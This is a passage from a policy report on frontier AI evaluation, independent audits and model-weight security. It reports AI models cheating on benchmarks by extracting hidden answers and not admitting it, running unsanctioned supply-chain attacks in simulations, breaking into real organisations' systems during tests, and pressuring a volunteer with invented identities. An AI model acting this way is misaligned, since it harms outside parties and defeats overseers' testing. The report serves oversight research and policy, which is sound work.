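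The evidence on elicitation is more worrying. AISI says its Zero Energy results show only the minimum the models can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved the results. The institute had switched off the safeguards and let runs continue for days, but it did not claim to have found the limit of the models' abilities.

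Barnett and Thiergart add that developers who test today's model to decide whether the next one will be safe must also assume that early warning signs, in the form of simpler abilities, will appear long enough before the dangerous abilities for them to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it in every run it finished. Sol may have got most of the way through, so a record of partial progress would probably have given more warning than the success rate alone.

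### How scoring changes the result

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

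The result therefore depended on what METR did with the runs in which it caught the model cheating. METR (2026) published three versions:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's normal method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

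The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already few. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

None of the three methods is obviously right. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown whether it can do the work, so counting the result as a success exaggerates its programming skill, while counting it as a failure may understate that skill. Someone worried about break-ins would also consider the ability to find hidden files part of the danger. METR considers none of the figures robust, but it concluded from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared that the model was not far beyond others of its time. This is a reasonable judgment, but it relies on evidence other than these figures, some of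 it from the company whose model METR was testing.

Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it when asked. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Two developers could therefore run the same tasks on equally capable models but publish time horizons that are not comparable, because they worded the instructions differently.

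Tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how much a single question helps to tell leading models apart:

usefulness = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the question is about as hard as the best models can manage, and falls as the question becomes too easy or too hard for all of them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models already know the question, for example because it was in the training data. As models improve, more questions become too easy, until the test is saturated, meaning that all the models get nearly full marks. SuperGLUE, a language test designed to be harder than its predecessor, reached that point within 18 months.

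AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but the test was out of date almost as soon as AISI used it. It can still provide a warning when a weaker developer's model first solves it. However, it can't show whether OpenAI's next model is slightly or vastly better than GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI can no longer cite a failure on it as reassurance. Once a model passes every available test of a dangerous skill, its developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

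### Before and after safeguards

A developer can test the bare model to measure what it can do, or the product with its safeguards in place to measure what users can get it to do. Two models might both refuse to attack a hospital in every test of the finished product, even though, without their filters and refusals, one can take over the hospital's network and the other can't get past the login page. If the developers publish only the tests of the finished products, the models look equally safe. But someone who stole the weights of the more capable model could remove its safeguards and use it to carry out the attack.

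Testing a model only without its safeguards can overstate the risk, because a dangerous model may have excellent safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, therefore argues for testing models both with and without them. It reviews leading developers' safety disclosures and finds that the developers rarely test both versions, use methods that differ between companies, and often report results too vaguely for policymakers to use. It recommends requiring developers to disclose both sets of capability results to approved government bodies.

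Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry as tests of capability. One bypass proves that a filter can fail, as the company that got past Fable 5's guardrails showed in June. If a team of testers finds no bypass in a month, the test shows only that the filter withstood that team for that long.

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra illustrates how far a result obtained without safeguards applies to a product that has them. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of whether the model, when given a cybersecurity exercise, tended to go beyond it and attack outside software projects, as models had done in real incidents. Other language models simulated everything that Astra dealt with, so it could not harm anyone. AISI turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block this sort of activity, to see what the model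 would attempt if nothing intervened.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The clearer instruction prevented most of the attacks, but 8% is still a high rate for a model that can attack other people's software.

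AISI measured the 29.2% with the classifiers off, in scenarios built around a kind of situation that had already gone wrong. Customers use the product with the classifiers on, and most will never create such a situation, so the figure is not the chance that the released product will attack someone. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. AISI disabled the same kind of classifier for both models, so comparing them still suggests that, in this kind of work, the newer product depends more on its classifiers than the older one did. This matters for anyone who uses the model without them, such as an outside tester or someone who has stolen the weights.

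OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because a hard security exercise offers more reasons to attack a stranger's software than everyday programming does. A developer that says its new model is "better aligned" has to specify the kind of work, and a company that wants to use the model for security testing should give more weight to AISI's result.

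A bad result in a test of a model's tendencies can also change what a company does. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The bar was OpenAI's own rather than a legal requirement, so the company could have lowered it.

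### When a test harms outsiders

In 2026 several evaluations led to the kind of break-in they were meant to measure. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the models did have a connection, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved, according to passages that Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his blog. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a developer that examined a sample of a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong.

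In September, Google confirmed a similar case, in which its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Irregular, the firm that ran the test, had unintentionally left internet access available, and in one case the imaginary target had the same name as a real company, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google says that the model stopped each time it identified what it had reached, and that it did no harm. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* lists Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that have reported similar incidents involving the same firm.

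These were mistakes in setting up the tests, but in AISI's July incident the institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, and real attackers have internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

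The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff shut the runs down within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring specifically for the test, and it had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Errors in some of the instructions had also made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted limits. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, is adding live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

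A law that requires more testing will probably cause more of these incidents unless it also regulates how developers test. Simulating everything, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. A reasonable rule would require developers to isolate dangerous tests by default, check the isolation themselves instead of relying on a contractor's assurance, monitor the runs live, and report any contact with outside systems. SB 53 mostly does not require that reporting.

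### What a law can demand

No developer can prove that its model lacks every dangerous capability, so a law that demanded such proof would get either false assurances or no models. It can demand that developers make a serious attempt to find the danger and describe the attempt well enough for others to judge it. The published summaries would then need to state:

- which dangers the developer tested for, and which known ones it did not;
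- how many runs it made, with what limits on time and money, and with which safeguards off;
- how it scored cheating, and how much the result would change under another method;
- what it found both before and after it added safeguards.

Most of this costs little once a test exists. At a median of $168 a run, the 12 Zero Energy runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in computing, so a developer has no good reason to stop after two. Building the test costs much more. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will spend too little on good tests because much of the benefit goes to others. They recommend sustained public funding, keeping the questions secret, and publishing the procedures. A disclosure law should also distinguish between questions and procedures, because requiring a developer to publish its test questions would spoil them for everyone.

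Barnett and Thiergart propose, in addition to disclosure, that outside experts review a developer's assumptions and that development stop if the developer can't justify them. They say nobody can yet justify those assumptions for harm that a model might cause by itself, so applying their rule to that kind of risk would in effect halt frontier development. Some people favour a halt, but a legislature that wants one should vote for it openly rather than impose it through a testing requirement that no company can pass.

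Legislators can make a positive result automatically trigger further duties, such as stronger security for the weights or a warning to the government, because one success is good evidence of a dangerous capability even if the test was imperfect. A clean result should not release a developer from duties that apply to every frontier model. These rules would give developers even more reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, so the law would also have to require a minimum testing effort, with safeguards off, enough runs, and time limits long enough for an attack that takes 42 hours.

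## Independent audits and government testing

A law can require a minimum amount of testing, but someone outside the company has to check that the company did this testing. Terms such as "independent assessment" can refer to three different activities. An outside test examines a model, as AISI's tests on simulated networks did. An audit checks whether a company did what the law or its own framework requires. In a release decision, a government decides whether the company may put a model on the market.

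Suppose a developer's framework promises ten runs of a simulated attack on a hospital before each release, with the model's safeguards off. A tester would run the simulation, an auditor would check the logs for all ten runs and ask who had seen the results, and an official with power over releases would decide whether the model could be sold. Because the audit checks whether the developer kept its promises, a developer could pass even if its model took over the hospital's network in every run. A developer with a harmless model would fail if it had stopped after two runs.

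Organizations use the term "third-party assessment" differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that support claims about their safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also uses the term for audits. A company that announces an independent assessment may therefore have agreed only to a test. OpenAI announced four assessments in November 2026, and thezvi's blog commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

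### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that assesses its own model decides how thoroughly to test, when to stop and what to record, and it earns money if the model goes on sale. This can distort the result even if nobody lies, because staff can interpret an ambiguous test in the way that lets the launch go ahead. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside evaluators to reduce these conflicts of interest and notice risks that insiders miss, but it warns that reliable evaluations are hard to build whoever runs them.

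An outside auditor removes only part of the conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the board, and created a regulator to inspect auditors. But the audited company still pays, and audits have also failed elsewhere since then. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably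 did not exist, although EY had approved its accounts for years.

The best evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

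AI auditors are in a weaker position than accountants in two ways. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules written by others, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge a company against a vague framework that the company wrote itself. There are also very few large frontier developers, so an audit firm that specialises in them can't easily afford to lose one as a client.

Some evaluators avoid charging developers fees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit will take no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But these evaluators still depend on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their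 privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right of access would reduce this dependence more than a ban on fees would.

### Binding rules, promises and a bill

The EU has gone furthest towards such a right. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using up-to-date methods and document the work. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider may do all of this itself. A voluntary code of practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators as well, with exceptions, for example when a company has searched and found nobody qualified.

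The European Commission can check the result. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough to establish whether the provider has complied, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must give access, which can include source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore test a model and make something close to a release decision, although the provider doesn't need permission beforehand.

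American and British government testers have no comparable right. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. Government testers take no fee from the developer and can use secret knowledge about weapons, so they are better placed than private firms to judge some of the worst dangers.

Illinois is the first US state to require audits. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review. The auditor needs proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and must be free of financial conflicts, though the developer presumably still pays its fee. It must judge whether the company substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. These controls determine whether managers would notice if an engineer skipped a promised test. A company that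 fails to obtain an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, makes it illegal from 2029 to sell an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering with the state. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the previous 12 months. Each report must describe its own limitations and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and the auditor must keep it for ten years.

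The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher, government-approved status as "independent verification organizations". If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit by one of these organizations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. That gives companies a reason to buy an audit voluntarily, but also to pick the most lenient approved auditor, so the rigor of these audits depends heavily on how strictly California grants and withdraws approval.

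Nine days later Newsom signed an order that made some deadlines about a year earlier. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for approval, and it must open the register of auditors the same year. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on placing approved auditors inside frontier companies, having them verify safety frameworks, and extending incident reports to any loss of control over a model. Extending the reports could close the gap that probably let OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents go unreported under SB 53.

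At the federal level, there are only two voluntary schemes and a bill. The schemes are the 2026 executive order on frontier models and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". Companies promised in it to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore meet its promise with a narrow test by an evaluator of its own choosing. The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), provides for licensed auditors and emergency powers but has no force unless Congress passes it.

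| Measure | What it does | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers evaluate models with systemic risk; the Commission can test them too | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Illinois law | Requires yearly outside audits of large developers | Binding, audits start in 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Set rules for auditors; companies need not hire one | Law, registration compulsory from 2029 |
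| Federal executive order | Sets up a scheme for frontier models | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Records companies' promise to use outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Would license auditors and let officials suspend models | Proposed |

### How much an auditor needs to see

Developers resist giving auditors deep access, mainly to protect trade secrets and private data, while auditors ask for as much as they can get. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure the value of this access.

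The researchers replaced the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it to reach the right verdict about another model. They varied how much access the probe had to the model's internals, how many questions and answers it had to work with, and how large the probe was. The lowest level of access, often called black-box access, gave the probe only the model's answer. The next level added the probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations on the way to an answer, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

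The simplest audit estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people. More access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more questions cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. The answers already contain the information such an audit needs, provided the auditor collects enough of them.

The results reversed when the developer might be cheating. In this simulation, the developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probe rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only answers scored about 0.5, however many it received. Access to the underlying scores added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05.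 Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7.

The third audit tested probes for detecting lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. A probe with the layer and 3,000 conversations scored 0.98. But the lies came from a benchmark in which the researchers had told the models to deceive. When the fully equipped probes were tested on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the probe for Llama did no better than chance.

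These numbers can't be copied into a statute because the classifiers were tiny, many of the published scores are the best of 64 runs, and no task resembled a search for dangerous capabilities. The paper still gives good reason to match access to the purpose of the audit. An auditor who suspects the company of tampering needs access to the model's internals, while one who measures bias in hiring may do better with more queries. Access to one hidden layer might also be enough for an auditor when the developer would never hand over the whole model.

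Secrecy can also protect an auditor's test questions, since a developer can't train its model on questions it never sees. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a test run using secure computation in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The same overview describes AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, founded in January 2026. AVERI has defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, which could help readers tell a quick inspection from a thorough one.

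A compliance audit also needs documents, logs, conversations with staff and time, which the experiments did not measure. The outside investigation of July's break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these matter. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. Reuters reports that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. There was then so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look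 independent at all* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to overcome the limits of short visits. They work inside the company for months and can follow a model through training and talk to employees. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access".

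Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't remove them. Even bank examiners don't guarantee safety. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. Embedded evaluators can only report what they find, so someone else has to act on it.

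In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this as the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

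Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was a commercial firm, Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which could create a conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron, which it also audited, is an obvious warning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The Accenture announcement acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

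OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

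Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with employees who have not been approved. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until it fired him, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to take back quietly.

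OpenAI replies that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also had no legal duty to invite assessors. But the two companies' terms show how much a voluntary scheme depends on the company hosting the assessors, and either company can change its terms.

Long access can also weaken evaluators' independence. People who share an office with a team for months may come to see problems as the team does, and they need the company's goodwill to stay. Outside auditors are more independent but see less. A regulator could reasonably use both, with embedded evaluators to find problems and a separate auditor, chosen by someone else, to check whether the company fixed them.

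### Publishing the findings

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later Anthropic had softened its position, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. In a signed letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

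An evaluator who reports a danger only to the developer has to rely on the developer to deal with it. Publishing the finding lets outsiders act on it and lets other experts judge the evaluator. If the audit stays private, other experts can't do this, but the company can still advertise that it was audited.

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as the danger of helping criminals. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to do the same. Training methods can also be very valuable to a rival, and evaluators may later work for one. But the same details can be relevant to how dangerous a model is, so redacting them may also remove the evidence for a conclusion.

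Publication might also make companies less willing to let evaluators in. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is a real argument for discretion when access is voluntary, but it is much weaker where the law requires an audit, because the company can't respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the next audit.

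Time limits and supervised redactions deal with most of the other objections. METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then said publicly whether it agreed with the company's reasons for its redactions. Readers who can't see the redacted passages at least learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were fair. This works only if the evaluator sees the full text and is allowed to criticise the redactions, as METR is under its current agreement with Anthropic.

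Some restrictions are harder to defend. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although one of the models in July's break-in was unreleased. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but no public authority will. Illinois's law may have a similar gap. According to National Law Review, developers must publish a redacted audit report and send it to state officials within 30 days of receiving it, which suggests that officials get the same redacted version as the public. A legislature could fix this by giving the regulator the complete text and the power to overrule redactions.

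The regulator and every evaluator would then hold material worth stealing. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

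## Securing model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can ignore every rule described so far. They can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines, and they will still have their copy if a government orders the developer to withdraw the model. The law therefore needs to separately require developers to prevent theft.

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), model weights are attractive to thieves because a model costs far more to train than to run. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with $1,000 for computing could produce about 200 million tokens, or 150 million words. The loss is also permanent. By early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked. RAND's examples are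 models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

### What to protect, and from whom

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the file is so large. According to RAND, the weights of leading models take up terabytes. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold a two-terabyte file to 1 megabit per second, copying the file takes about six months, which gives security staff time to notice. At 100 megabits per second, it takes less than two days. Few people need to copy the file, since staff can usually use the model through an interface that returns answers without releasing the weights. However, according to the talk *Security*, hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

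An attacker may be able to steal a model without taking the file that holds its weights, by asking the model a large number of questions and training another model on its answers. This is a form of distillation. RAND counts it among the ways to steal a model, but most of the experts it consulted were very unsure how well such attacks work.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. An engineer can memorize an important idea, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. In a later report, RAND extended its work to these methods and found them "far harder to contain", because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. However, a thief can use stolen weights at once but would still have to pay for a training run to use a stolen method.

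Insiders can also do damage without taking anything. An employee could secretly retrain a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase, and every customer would then use the altered version. SB 53 covers "modification" of weights as well as their transfer. RAND's analysis covers only theft and copying, so a developer that does well on RAND's scale has not shown that it can prevent tampering.

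AI agents working inside a company may also have access to its systems. SB 53 refers to "internal or external parties", and it is unclear whether an agent counts as a party. But the law separately requires a developer's framework to address the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use.

### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined a security level for each:

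| Security level | Attackers that the developer should usually be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes to the weights. The routes range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts helped score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each route was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. A defence is first required at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes were probably feasible only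 for the top two classes, so a developer needs defences against them only at SL4 and SL5.

The scores describe a single operation, but a valuable model will attract many. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). RAND also warns that its scores may be too low for states, whose best operations often stay secret for years. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security.

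The speaker in *Security* says that the level leading developers have reached is "not publicly stated anywhere" and then gives a personal estimate. Work on the highest level is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from May 2026, claims only that the system it describes "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

RAND's scores reflect what was feasible for attackers in 2024, and RAND cautioned that this could change substantially. Attackers have since improved. A criminal group with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened network in every run, might manage digital attacks that once required a state, though it would still have to bribe engineers without the model's help. Because the security levels are defined by which attackers a developer can stop, rather than by a fixed set of precautions, a developer that reached SL3 in 2024 and has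 changed nothing since may have slipped below it.

### What the laws require

California's duty to describe and follow security practices applies to "unreleased model weights", but the statute doesn't define "unreleased". It could mean the weights of models not yet on sale, or any weights the developer has not made public, including those of models customers already pay to use. The broader reading makes more sense, since a thief gains just as much from stealing the weights of a model already on sale, but a developer could argue for the narrower one.

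The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording, effective from 2028. The yearly audit it requires also covers the framework, so an outside auditor will check whether the company follows its own security rules.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and its voluntary code of practice sets out one way to provide it. Signatories commit to protecting the model and its physical infrastructure well enough to make the risk of theft and unauthorised access "acceptable" (*Code of Practice*, copy published by Zacherl, 2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on a stated "Security Goal" and include preventing unauthorised network access and guarding against insiders. These commitments are stricter than a duty to describe security practices, although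 signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

| | California | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of security | The developer's own | The developer's own, with a yearly audit (both from 2028) | Risk of theft must be acceptable |
| When a developer must report theft | Within 15 days, if it causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, if it causes death or injury (from 2027) | Within 5 days, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
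| Who sees the full details | Nobody outside, as a rule | The auditor (from 2028) | The EU's AI Office |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, reports the five-day deadline. The theft of a leading model's weights would presumably count as a serious breach. The European rule is much better on this point, because if a criminal group copies a model that can break into hospital computer systems, hospitals need a warning before anyone is hurt.

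Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to include enforceable minimum standards. The group cited a version of New York's RAISE Act that required reasonable cybersecurity protections. Amendments later brought the act into line with California's law. The group would also let federal agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

The case for minimum standards is stronger in security than in most other parts of AI regulation. Testing for dangerous capabilities is a young field, but security experts are familiar with most of RAND's 38 attack routes. They largely agreed on what criminals and other weaker attackers can do, though they disagreed far more about what states can do. A legislature could therefore require something like SL3 with reasonable confidence today, but detailed rules for SL5 would be guesswork. It would have to review the standard often because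 attackers are improving quickly.

### The Commission's questions

In late August 2026, weeks after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, that they were required to answer, and that the subjects included copyright and safety risks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies about their safety and security measures, and notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. However, a request can be the first step towards an investigation, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

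The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and none of the accounts mentions a question about stolen weights. The two problems overlap only in part. A thief might use the same gap that lets an agent send messages out of a sealed environment, but a gap that lets out a few thousand messages may be far too narrow for terabytes of weights. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, did warn that very capable models could one day fall into terrorists' hands. To assess that danger, the Commission would have to ask who can copy the weights, from which machines, and how quickly anyone would notice.

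### Proof that can't be published

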